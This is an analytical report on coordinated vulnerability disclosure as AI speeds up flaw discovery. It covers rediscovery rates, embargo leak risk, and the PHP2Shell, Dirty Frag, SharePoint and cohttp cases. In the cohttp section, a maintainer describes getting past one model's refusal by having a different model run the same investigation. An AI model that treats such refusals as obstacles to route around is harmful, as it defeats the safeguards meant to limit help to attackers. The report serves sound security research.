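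Rescorla argued carefully and made several assumptions that favoured the other side, but he also assumed that people find flaws in random order. If researchers and attackers look in the same places with the same tools, they are more likely to find the same flaws than the total number of flaws suggests. Rescorla also described the data as in "quite bad shape". By contrast, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which used better records from Firefox and from Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, found that discovering and patching flaws does make it harder for attackers to find them.

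AI weakens Rescorla's conclusion further because it raises *p*. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a contest between vendors, users and a hacker, and similarly finds that publishing flaws can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for unknown ones. So AI makes it riskier to keep flaws secret for long, but also more worthwhile to report them at all.

### How often two people find the same flaw

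Both arguments depend on how often separate parties find the same flaw, and studies disagree about the rate. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7 per cent of them. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system. It was 3.4 per cent for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that represented just two flaws out of 57. Earlier estimates ranged from 1 to 9 per cent.

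A study published the same year by the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, found much lower rates. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart measured how many flaws in a private stock had since become public through someone else's work. According to CyberScoop, the share was 0.87 per cent after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years.

Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to vendors, often for a reward, in software that many others were searching. The RAND flaws belonged to people who wanted to keep using them and may have been harder to find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the RAND dataset small and possibly unusual. It adds that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while the greater worry is that another country's spies will find them and keep them secret.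 Neither study could observe flaws that attackers found and kept to themselves.

The timing of rediscovery matters as much as the rate. On Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of second reports came within a month of the first. One explanation is that researchers follow the same leads, as when two teams found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years. But Herr and colleagues could see second reports only until a flaw became public, because people have little reason to report a published flaw. Their data therefore leave out late rediscoveries and overstate the share that happen early.

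These figures also predate capable language models, so they are better read as a lower limit for popular software today. They are evidence of exposure, but not of timed attacks.

### How long a secret lasts

Small daily risks add up over a long embargo. If a secret flaw has a 1 per cent chance of becoming known each day, through rediscovery or a leak, the probability that it is still secret after *d* days is 0.99^*d*, which is 0.93 after 7 days and 0.40 after 90.

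The 1 per cent figure is invented. It is about a hundred times the rate implied by the RAND figure for 90 days, and far too low for Anand's online store, where ten other people reported the flaw within six weeks. The real rate for a given flaw could be almost anywhere between the RAND rate and the store's.

Telling more people adds to the risk. Suppose each additional company that joins the embargo has a further 0.1 per cent chance a day of letting the secret out, independently of the others. The probabilities of survival are then:

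| Additional companies | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.16 | less than 0.01 |

With 50 additional companies, a secret is as likely to get out in one week as it would be in six weeks without them. In a real embargo, the risk would vary over time, probably rising near the end, when every participant is preparing an announcement. In the November case that angered Space Rogue, another security company published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch.

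Leaving companies out also causes problems, because they can't prepare a fix for their own customers. Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, complained in 2026 that the people who found one Linux flaw had told the system's core developers but not the companies that distribute Linux. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more disclosures that involve several parties, because AI-assisted researchers are all examining the same basic code that many products depend on.

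Organisations' deadlines reflect these different needs. CERT/CC set its default at 45 days in 2000. Linux distributors share unpublished flaws on a private mailing list with a maximum embargo of 14 days, which is reasonable for companies that mostly have to test and package a fix somebody else has written. The usual standard for software companies was 90 days, which Project Zero and Anthropic have both recently abandoned. At a daily risk of 1 per cent, the probability that a flaw would stay secret is 0.87 for a 14-day embargo, 0.64 for 45 days, and 0.40 for 90 days.

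### The argument over length

People who defend long embargoes doubt that rediscovery is as easy as critics suppose. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) relays several arguments from colleagues of Stanley, who coordinates flaw reports for large open-source projects with a 90-day maximum, which these colleagues want to keep. One is that public language models are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find the same flaw with one amounts to saying that anyone could find any flaw given enough time and money. Another is that if a developer asks a public model for help with a secret flaw, the embargo will end before the model can learn about it, because new data takes about six months to reach such models. Stanley is not sure that developers can rely on either this delay or the model operators' promises of confidentiality.

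Others would cut embargoes to a few days, and shorten them further as AI improves. They argue that a long embargo makes a flaw seem less urgent than it is and restricts who may work on the fix. In one Linux case in 2026, a second researcher reported the same flaw nine hours after the first. Linux developers have long published fixes without explaining them, but this is no longer safe because AI can cheaply check every code change for signs of a security problem. AI also helps defenders write fixes faster, so an embargo once too short to be useful may now be long enough. Anand similarly wants vendors to start work on a critical flaw as soon as it is reported, and researchers to stop waiting 90 days.

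A third group would publish many flaws as soon as someone reports them. In October 2026 curl, a data-transfer tool that much other software relies on, began sending reports of low and medium severity to its public bug list. Bressers wants other projects to do the same, mainly for the sake of volunteers exhausted by secrecy. Stanley adds that a public report lets the whole community help with the fix. Stanley also reports that the flood of private reports is already causing more accidental leaks, so projects that try to keep flaws secret may fail. Bressers admits to speculating from experience, and concedes that a critical flaw left public for months might help attackers.

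Red Hat takes the opposite view. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that a process run by people and based on trust is still needed, however fast AI finds flaws and builds attacks. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) explains that specialists still have to confirm each flaw, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and advise the people who run the systems. This work requires coordination, which depends on trust that machines can't supply. Space Rogue makes a similar point more angrily, calling an embargo an agreement between people who are trying to solve a problem before criminals exploit it. But if an embargoed flaw leaks, Red Hat moves to publish immediately so that customers know the risk.

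Trust can prevent leaks, but it can't stop an outsider with a language model, who has promised nothing, from rediscovering the flaw. In the table above, even if all 50 companies were perfectly discreet, the chance of keeping a secret for 90 days would only rise back to 0.40. Fox's argument is therefore strongest for short embargoes with many participants, where leaks are the main danger, and weakest for long ones.

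Some of the disagreement also comes from people having different flaws in mind. Curl's rule leaves the most serious reports private, and Anand's complaint is mostly about critical flaws that vendors treat as routine. It would be consistent for a project to publish minor flaws immediately and keep critical ones secret for a week. It is harder to decide how long to keep a critical flaw secret when it takes months to fix. That depends on how often attackers find such flaws during an embargo, which none of the rediscovery studies measured.

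### Two cases from cryptography

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who produced a message or a piece of software. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic published an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found it in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

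An embargo would have protected nobody, because nobody was using HAWK. In Rescorla's inequality, *C*pub was close to zero, so reporting was worthwhile even if the chance of rediscovery was small. Secrecy would also have done some harm, because reviewers would have kept studying a broken scheme and companies might have prepared to adopt it. An embargo would have been justified only if the method also worked against a scheme already in use.

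Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about flaws they found in cryptography. They say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping anyone develop new attacks.

Software companies can often patch a program in weeks, but replacing a cryptographic scheme that is built into devices, payment systems and communication protocols could take years. A 90-day deadline would not change that, and there is no single vendor to pressure. Publishing the details now could give attackers a method that many users could not defend against, but the flaw would have to stay secret until the replacement was finished. The chance that somebody else would make a flaw public within five years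 is about 25 per cent at RAND's rate of 5.7 per cent a year, and about 70 per cent at the Android rate. Both rates come from ordinary software flaws before AI was searching for them, so they are only a rough guide to cryptography. The price of the HAWK attack suggests that any government with access to a similar model could afford to look for such flaws. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supports careful disclosure but warns that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

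A compromise would be to announce which scheme needs replacing without explaining the attack. Users could then begin the slow part of the work while the method stayed secret, but attackers would know where to look. Suppose that without a warning the replacement takes ten years and an attacker has a 6 per cent chance of finding the weakness each year. The secret then has a 54 per cent chance of lasting until the replacement is finished. If a warning cuts the replacement to four years but doubles the annual risk to 12 per cent, that chance rises to 60 per cent. If it triples the risk to 18 per cent, the chance falls to 45 per cent. The warning is worthwhile in the first case but not the second, and with AI doing the searching it is hard to say which case is more realistic.

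Replacing a flawed encryption scheme would not undo all the harm, because an attacker who had recorded old messages could still read them after everyone had switched.

Such a weakness would also have high persistence in Axelrod and Iliev's model, so its finder could wait until the stakes were high to use it, with little risk of losing it. An attacker who only wanted to read intercepted messages unnoticed would lose little by starting at once.

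## How embargoes fail: PHP, Linux and SharePoint

An embargo can fail in three ways. Someone who knows the secret may leak it, on purpose or by mistake. An outsider may rediscover the flaw independently, or may infer it from a visible clue, such as a change to public code. A leak is the most likely to reveal the release date along with the flaw.

### PHP: a fix that took two years

The programming language PHP runs about 70 per cent of the websites whose server language is known. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit.

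The security team drew up several competing fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions maintained by other people. The team needed consensus to choose one and couldn't reach it. Nobody knew of a way to exploit the flaw, so other problems seemed more urgent, and the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the developers, calls this "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a shortage of staff. The staff shortage caused ordinary delay, but the delay from requiring consensus was procedural, and the team is now moving towards majority decisions. It is unclear whether websites were exposed during those two years, because nobody has shown that an attacker could have used the flaw then.

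The urgency changed when researchers used AI to search PHP for flaws. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gives open-source projects access to non-public security models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). The security firm Calif began auditing PHP under the programme on 30 July 2026. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. The security company Wiz followed on 24 August.

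The Foundation says OpenAI's report was independent, whereas Krazit describes OpenAI and Wiz as verifying Calif's discovery. Even if the Foundation is right, the two discoveries are weak evidence of how soon an outsider would have found the flaw, because both teams were in the same programme and were examining the same code at the same time, probably with similar tools.

Writing the fix was slow because the faulty assumption ran through so much of PHP. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) reports 390 changed files. The project also publishes only source code, and most users get PHP already packaged by someone else. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes the coalition that prepared for the release. Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the makers of other ready-to-run versions had to package the fix. OpenAI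 and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts, and firewall companies such as Cloudflare wrote rules to protect sites that would not update immediately. Nils Adermann, a board member of the Foundation, put the number of vendors at close to 100.

The timetable below combines these accounts with several others. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times of the leaks, and *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) covers Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-to-run software. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports what reached a network of honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (PHP Architect, 2026) gives the time the code went out.

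| 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to exploit it |
| 27 August | The PHP team opens a private advisory |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more ways to exploit it |
| 25 September | Developers propose a fix |
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP |
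| 17 October | Amazon records the first known attempt |
| 18 October | Developers complete the final version of the fix |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official identifiers begin circulating online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys receive a first suspicious request |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
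| 21 October, 13:35 | A PHP release manager publishes the corrected code |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Official release |
| 21 October, 16:21 | OffSeq's decoys receive the first clear attempt |

The embargo lasted 71 days. Developers took 45 days to propose a fix and another 23 to finish it, so the embargo held back a finished fix for only about three days, while distributors were still packaging it. A 45-day deadline like CERT/CC's would have expired on the day the proposed fix appeared. Rushing might have produced a worse fix, and even the released one had a gap. A month later, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) described a patch for that gap, among others.

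### The leaks of 20 October

The first leak to spread widely was a post on the forum Hacker News. Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that the post gave the two identifiers, the PHP versions allegedly affected and a release date. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Calif's video appeared a few hours later, and copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it.

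Not all of these leaks were deliberate. Daubois writes that several people "chose not to wait", but the forum user apologised and said they had not known of any embargo. In Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user says they wanted to alert people who follow PHP's four-week release cycle. If that is true, the breach happened earlier, when an informed person told someone who had not agreed to the embargo.

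The secret lasted ten weeks and came out two days before the planned release, when probably more people knew it than ever before. This is only one case, but it fits the expectation that leaks become more likely towards the end of an embargo.

The leaks helped defenders as well as attackers. Before them, website owners didn't know their sites were vulnerable, so they couldn't take them offline as a precaution. After the leaks, EU and British authorities told owners to prepare, and CERT-EU suggested disconnecting sites that could not be patched immediately. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. But much of the advice circulating was poor. Daubois found that the most popular stopgap applied to only one of the two flaws, and that none of the write-ups mentioned the measure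 that PHP's advisory listed first for the other flaw.

The sources disagree about some of the dates:

- *The planned release.* Poireault gives 21 October as the scheduled date and treats the forum post's 22 October as an error. The Foundation says it moved the release forward from the 22nd because of the leaks. Daubois also quotes watchTowr's complaint that everyone was "supposed to wait until Thursday", which was the 22nd. The forum post therefore probably had the original day right.
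- *The first rumours.* Greig puts them on 19 October, and Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says news began to leak that Monday. The Foundation says the process worked well until the 20th.
- *The release itself.* PHP Architect has the code going out at 13:35 UTC, and a joint statement quoted in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) gives 13:40. Daubois gives 14:00, the time PHP had announced.

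### The Chainguard dispute

Chainguard published its fixed software more than six hours before everyone else. Like other distributors, it had received the patch in advance on the understanding that it would wait.

Barnes reports that Lorenc defended the decision on three grounds. First, Chainguard had found the flaw easily. On 16 October one of the original researchers said only that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard told an advanced AI model to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP, and some of what it found matched the original report. Second, much of the information was already public. Third, by Tuesday night several security companies in the disclosure group had confirmed seeing exploits in use. Lorenc says disclosure guidelines allow an early release then. He also says anyone could download Chainguard's software, not just its customers.

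Adermann replied that there were "no confirmed exploits", only people probing and trying. He also said Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team, while Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Barnes points out that neither says exactly who received the notice or when. The Foundation's main complaint is that an attacker could take apart Chainguard's fixed version to find the flaw while other PHP users still had no fix to install.

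Both sides accept that an embargo can end early. In its notice, PHP reserved the right to release sooner if details became public or if there was evidence of active exploitation. The two sides disagree about whether failed attempts count as evidence of active exploitation. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) confirms that several companies saw attempts before the patches, as Lorenc had said. But the Foundation says it knew of no functional exploit at the time of release, and experts were still saying two days later that no attempt had succeeded. Successful exploitation was not confirmed until 27 October (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*).

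Lorenc's strongest point is that others could easily rediscover the flaw, but this supports an earlier release for everyone rather than for one distributor. Chainguard's early release protected only the people who could install its version, and it gave attackers material for finding the flaw on every other PHP site. Researchers with language models can now turn a patch into an attack quickly enough for a six-hour lead to matter, though nobody has shown that an attacker used those hours. Still, a distributor that believes an embargo has failed would do less harm by pressing the whole group to publish, even if some members then release before their packages are ready.

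Chainguard's discovery is also hard to classify, because its staff worked out the details themselves, but only after they received a tip about where to look. When AI can do the searching, a hint that a serious flaw exists can be almost as useful as a description of it.

### Where the first attempts came from

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon detected an exploitation attempt on 17 October, three days before the identifiers leaked. Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real system, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026), so it does not establish that an attacker already had the flaw. PHP Architect adds that the release managers' chat contained no sign of successful exploitation before the release. Sophos also withdrew an early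 report of a successful attack and said it had seen only a few failed ones, according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026).

Independent rediscovery could explain Amazon's observation. Chainguard needed one night to find the flaw, and an attacker with a similar model might have found it without a hint. A leak is equally possible, since many companies knew of the flaw by then. The request may also have come from a defender. Distributors were testing the fix and firewall companies were preparing rules, and a careless test on the open internet could look like an attack.

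The date slightly favours a leak or a test. If a lone attacker had been equally likely to begin on any of the embargo's 71 days, the chance of beginning in roughly the last four would be about 6 per cent. But the risk of rediscovery may have been rising as models improved, and one ambiguous observation is weak evidence. This doesn't settle which it was, but more detail about the request would help. Copied peculiarities of Calif's demonstration would point to a leak, while a different route to the same flaw would point to rediscovery.

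OffSeq's first suspicious request came about 16 hours before the patch, seven hours after the identifiers began circulating and two hours after Calif's video. The natural explanation is that someone was reacting to the leaks. OffSeq is less confident in attributing this request to PHP2Shell because it lacked a feature of the later, clearer attempts. That feature had not appeared on OffSeq's decoys in the six weeks before 20 October. Its absence is mild evidence against widespread earlier use, but a small network of decoys could easily miss a careful attacker with a few chosen targets.

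### Dirty Frag: a secret in public code

Linux developers often publish a fix without explaining it and tell only a closed list of security engineers why it matters. The embargo then covers only the fix's importance, so it relies on outsiders overlooking that fix among many others.

In May 2026 the embargo on a Linux flaw now known as Dirty Frag failed within days. Another Linux flaw, Copy Fail, had just become public, and the researcher Hyunwoo Kim immediately saw that its fixes were insufficient. Kim shared a patch for the remaining problem the same day and reported the danger privately. Nine hours after Kim's report, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the same flaw. Then an outsider noticed the public patch, understood what it was for and said so publicly. The developers treated the embargo as over, and the full details came out.

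Chen rediscovered the flaw, while the outsider inferred it from a visible clue. But Copy Fail had probably drawn both Kim and Chen to the same part of Linux, so their reports were not as independent as two random searches would be. The two teams that found Heartbleed within days of each other fit the same pattern. Publishing one flaw makes rediscovery of nearby flaws much more likely, so there is reason to keep embargoes on those flaws especially short.

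In an informal test, three language models identified the Dirty Frag change as a security fix when they could look up the change and its description. When given only the changed code, one rated it as certainly a security fix, one as probably a fix and one as probably not. Each model had a single try, and the test didn't measure how often they would flag harmless changes. An attacker who had to investigate a hundred false alarms for every real flaw would gain much less, though AI could do some of that checking.

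PHP's developers left no comparable clue because they kept the corrected code private until the day of release, which meant it got somewhat less testing and review. Linux's developers may soon have to choose between keeping the code private too and explaining the change immediately.

### SharePoint and Microsoft's partners

Organisations use Microsoft SharePoint to share documents. In May 2025, at a hacking contest in Berlin, a researcher from Viettel Cyber Security combined two flaws to take over a SharePoint server. Trend Micro, the security company that ran the contest, passed the details to Microsoft. Microsoft released patches on 8 July, its monthly patch day.

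Attackers already knew about the flaws. In *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), Microsoft dates the first attempts to exploit them to 7 July and attributes attacks to three groups based in China. The patches were also incomplete. On 18 July the Dutch company Eye Security discovered a much larger wave of attacks that bypassed the patches, and it later counted about 400 victims. Microsoft began releasing stronger patches on 20 July.

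The attackers may have learned of the SharePoint flaws through a leak from the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which gives security companies early details of flaws so that they can prepare protections for their customers. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro told Reuters that members had received notices about the SharePoint flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The first known attempts to exploit them also came on 7 July. Childs thought a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether there had been one. The programme had leaked before, and in 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

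Microsoft and Childs together established that, before the patch, members had the details and attackers were trying to use the same flaws. Neither showed that any member passed the details on. The attackers could plausibly have found the flaws themselves, because the contest's organisers had publicly described in May what kinds of flaw the winning attack combined. An attacker who started looking then had 52 days. Espionage groups can also learn secrets in other ways, such as breaking into the computers of people who know them.

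In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had restricted some Chinese companies' access to the programme. Members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government would no longer receive demonstration code, only a general written description released at the same time as the patch. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products within 48 hours. Microsoft declined to say what its investigation had found, so the restriction is a precaution and not an admission that a leak occurred. Customers of the affected companies may now get protection later than others.

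### Did anyone strike because of the embargo?

The outsider who exposed Dirty Frag published the flaw, and there is no evidence that either that person or Chen attacked anybody. That leaves three groups of possible attackers to compare with the four conditions:

| Attempts | Harm possible | Procedure held back the response | Attacker knew the timing | Striking then paid better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
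| PHP, 17 October | Unclear | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| PHP, after the leaks and before the patch | Unclear; the PHP team saw no working exploit | Yes | Anyone could | Probably, for anyone with a working exploit |
| SharePoint, 7 July | Very likely | Probably; the patch was due the next day | Patch day was public, but inclusion of these flaws was not | Probably |

The SharePoint case comes closest to a timed attack. Attackers who learned that a patch was a day away had good reason to use the flaws while every server was still vulnerable. If the first attempt had been equally likely on any of the 53 days from the contest to the patch, the chance of it falling on the last day before the patch would have been about 2 per cent.

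But a leak could explain the date even if the attackers didn't choose it. They may have received the details on 7 July and used them at once. If they had instead held the details since 24 June, they chose to wait almost two weeks, perhaps until the patch was close. As with ransomware, the answer depends on when the attackers became able to strike, and nobody has published that. 7 July is also only the earliest attack date that Microsoft found, and quieter attacks may have come before it.

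The PHP attackers had better information about timing than an ordinary embargo provides, because the team publicly announced that the window would close at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, and the first clear attempt OffSeq recorded came more than two hours after the official release. If knowing the date had been what mattered, attacks should have peaked in the hours before it. Most of these attackers probably didn't yet know how to exploit the flaw when they learned the date.

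## The time between a published fix and an installed one

Most of the attackers who tried to exploit the PHP flaws began after the fix came out. The embargo was over, but each website stayed at risk until its owner updated it. The *patch gap* is the time between the moment a fix becomes visible and the moment the systems at risk have it installed. It usually runs through five steps:

| Step | Who acts | What can cause delay |
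|---|---|---|
| Fix becomes visible | Developer | Nothing yet; the gap starts here |
| Packaging | Distributors | Building and checking a version for each system |
| Release | Developer, distributors | Public review, or a fixed release date |
| Testing | Users' organisations | Checking that the update breaks nothing else |
| Installation | Users' organisations | Waiting for approval or a maintenance period |

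A company that keeps its code private usually reveals a fix only when it releases the update, so the gap starts at release. An open-source project may publish a fix days before anyone can install it.

Late CVE numbers can also delay installation. Security staff use these official identifiers to look up flaws. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone. His project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. CVE numbers used to arrive in two or three days and now take three to four weeks. Craig-Wood releases the fixes anyway and marks their numbers as pending, but an organisation that chooses its updates by CVE number could overlook the fixes until the numbers arrive.

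Only the delays that a rule requires, such as a fixed period of testing, make the gap a procedural window.

### What a fix reveals

A flaw can sit unnoticed among millions of lines of code, but its fix may change only ten of them. An attacker can find those lines by comparing the fixed version with the old one, which is called *patch diffing*. This is harder when the source code is private, because the attacker has to compare compiled programs instead of readable text. The announcement of the fix gives further clues, since it usually names the affected component and describes the danger. The attacker still has to work out what the old lines allowed and how to reach them from outside.

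PentesterLab (2026) compares the problem of fixing a flaw without revealing it to the Allies' use of decrypted Enigma messages in the Second World War. The Allies sometimes left intelligence unused because acting on it would have shown the Germans that their code was broken. Developers can't leave a serious flaw unfixed for long, so they eventually have to reveal it.

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) cites an older experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87 per cent) when given their published descriptions, but only one (7 per cent) without them. Current models are far better at finding flaws unaided, so the difference is probably smaller now. They are also faster. Madhavapeddy lists two flaws from 2026 in the AI-related tools marimo and Langflow, where the first attempted attacks came 9 and 20 hours after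 the announcement, respectively, even though nobody had published attack code for the marimo flaw.

The effect on exposure depends on how quickly a user installs fixes. Suppose attackers once needed ten days to turn a fix into an attack and now need 30 minutes:

| User installs the fix after | Exposure when an attack took 10 days | Exposure when it takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | None | About 5 days |
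| 14 days | 4 days | About 14 days |
| 60 days | 50 days | About 60 days |

When attackers exploit published fixes sooner, users who install fixes promptly lose the most, because they used to be safe. The slowest user was already exposed for 50 days, so ten more make little difference. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, nevertheless expect AI to hurt slow organisations badly. Their stronger reason is that AI may make each attack cheaper. Many badly defended companies have escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheaper attacks would make those companies worth attacking, even if they install updates no more slowly than before.

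### The cohttp case

Programs written in OCaml use the Cohttp library to send and receive web pages. In August 2026 Madhavapeddy, one of the library's maintainers, received a private report of a flaw that could let outsiders read files a web server should not share. Someone had found the flaw with Anthropic's Claude Fable.

Before studying the proposed fix in detail, Madhavapeddy tried to find the flaw by asking his AI agent to investigate how the library's affected code handled file paths. Claude Fable refused because Madhavapeddy was not in the Anthropic programme that permits such work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, did the investigation and found several related problems. The agent then built a working attack on a test server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy concluded that attackers now need only a rumour of a flaw to develop an attack.

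Madhavapeddy's agent had a better hint than most rumours would provide, though. The hint specified which code to examine and what kind of mistake to look for, and he knew there was something to find. He reports no run without the hint, so the test doesn't show how much it helped. A fuller experiment would give agents the same code with a precise hint, a vague one, a false one or none, and count both discoveries and false alarms.

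Madhavapeddy then proposed the fix in public so that more people could review it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff*, dates the proposal to 14 August. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's own website was receiving requests that tried the same kind of trick. He released the fixed version on 22 August, so the public review gave attackers about eight days to read the fix before users had a release to install. Cornelißen puts the gap at two weeks, counting to 28 August, the day Willison linked to Madhavapeddy's post.

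It is less certain that the proposal caused the requests. Automated programs try such tricks on websites all the time, and Madhavapeddy doesn't say how often his site normally sees them. If they arrive at random, once every six hours on average, the chance of at least one in a given ten minutes is about 3 per cent, rising to about 15 per cent if they average one an hour. But he says the requests matched the exact pattern of the flaw, which makes coincidence less likely. A watcher could also have guessed that a maintainer's website ran his own library.

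Even if the link is real, a single incident shows only that somebody reacted this quickly once. To learn how often this happens, maintainers could compare requests to cohttp servers and to unrelated servers before and after many proposed changes, including harmless ones. A jump in requests only on cohttp servers, and only after security fixes, would be hard to explain by chance.

### What time-to-exploit measures

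The best-known figures on attackers' speed come from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Mandiant measures *time-to-exploit*, which Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes as the average time taken to exploit a flaw before or after the release of a patch. For each flaw that attackers are known to have used, analysts count the days from the patch to the first known attack, using a negative number if the attack came first, and then average the results.

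The first three figures below come from Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*. The 2023 figure comes from the same Help Net Security article, and the last two come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Period | Mean time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
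| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the last figure to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That may be true, but a negative mean doesn't show it. Take ten invented flaws, with first attacks at these numbers of days after the patch:

−120, −40, 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 14, 21, 35

Attackers waited for the patch in eight of the ten cases, but one flaw at −120 brings the mean down to −7. Without that flaw, the mean would be nearly 6. The median is 4.

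In Mandiant's 2023 data, attackers struck before the patch in 97 of 138 cases (70 per cent), but the mean time of attack was 5 days after the patch because some of the other 41 attacks came very late. Most attacks in this sample therefore already came before the patch, and the mean crossing zero in 2024 did not mark the start of that pattern.

The mean can also fall because a larger share of flaws is attacked before the patch. That share rose from 62 per cent in 2021–22 to 70 per cent. If those attacks came 20 days before the patch on average, the rise alone would have cut the overall mean from 32 days to 21. If they came 100 days before it, the rise would have cut the mean to 4, which would explain the entire fall. The earlier drop from 44 days to 32 is better evidence of faster attacks, because the share hardly changed.

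The dates of attacks are uncertain. Victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. If investigators get better at tracing the earliest attack, the measured time-to-exploit falls even if attackers don't change what they do.

Time-to-exploit is also a poor guide to the patch gap. An attacker who strikes before the patch exists can't have learned of the flaw from it, and faster installation would not have stopped the attack. The mean includes only the first attack on each flaw, so it leaves out later attackers. At least two groups used the SharePoint flaws before Microsoft's stronger patches in July 2025, and three more began using them afterwards. A customer who installed the patches promptly could still have avoided those three.

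### How many flaws attackers use

Mandiant's mean includes only flaws that are known to have been attacked. If the ten invented flaws came from a list of 700, the typical flaw on the list would be one of the other 690, which have no known attack and therefore no time-to-exploit.

Those proportions are close to the real ones. VulnCheck, a security company, keeps a list of flaws with evidence of exploitation. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that it added 495 in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of all the flaws published in that period. The ratio was 2.7 per cent at its peak in late 2023. But many of the 495 were old flaws that attackers had only just begun to use, so 1.4 per cent is not exactly the share of new flaws that attackers will ever exploit. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks down the delays:

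| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before or on the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 156 | 32% |
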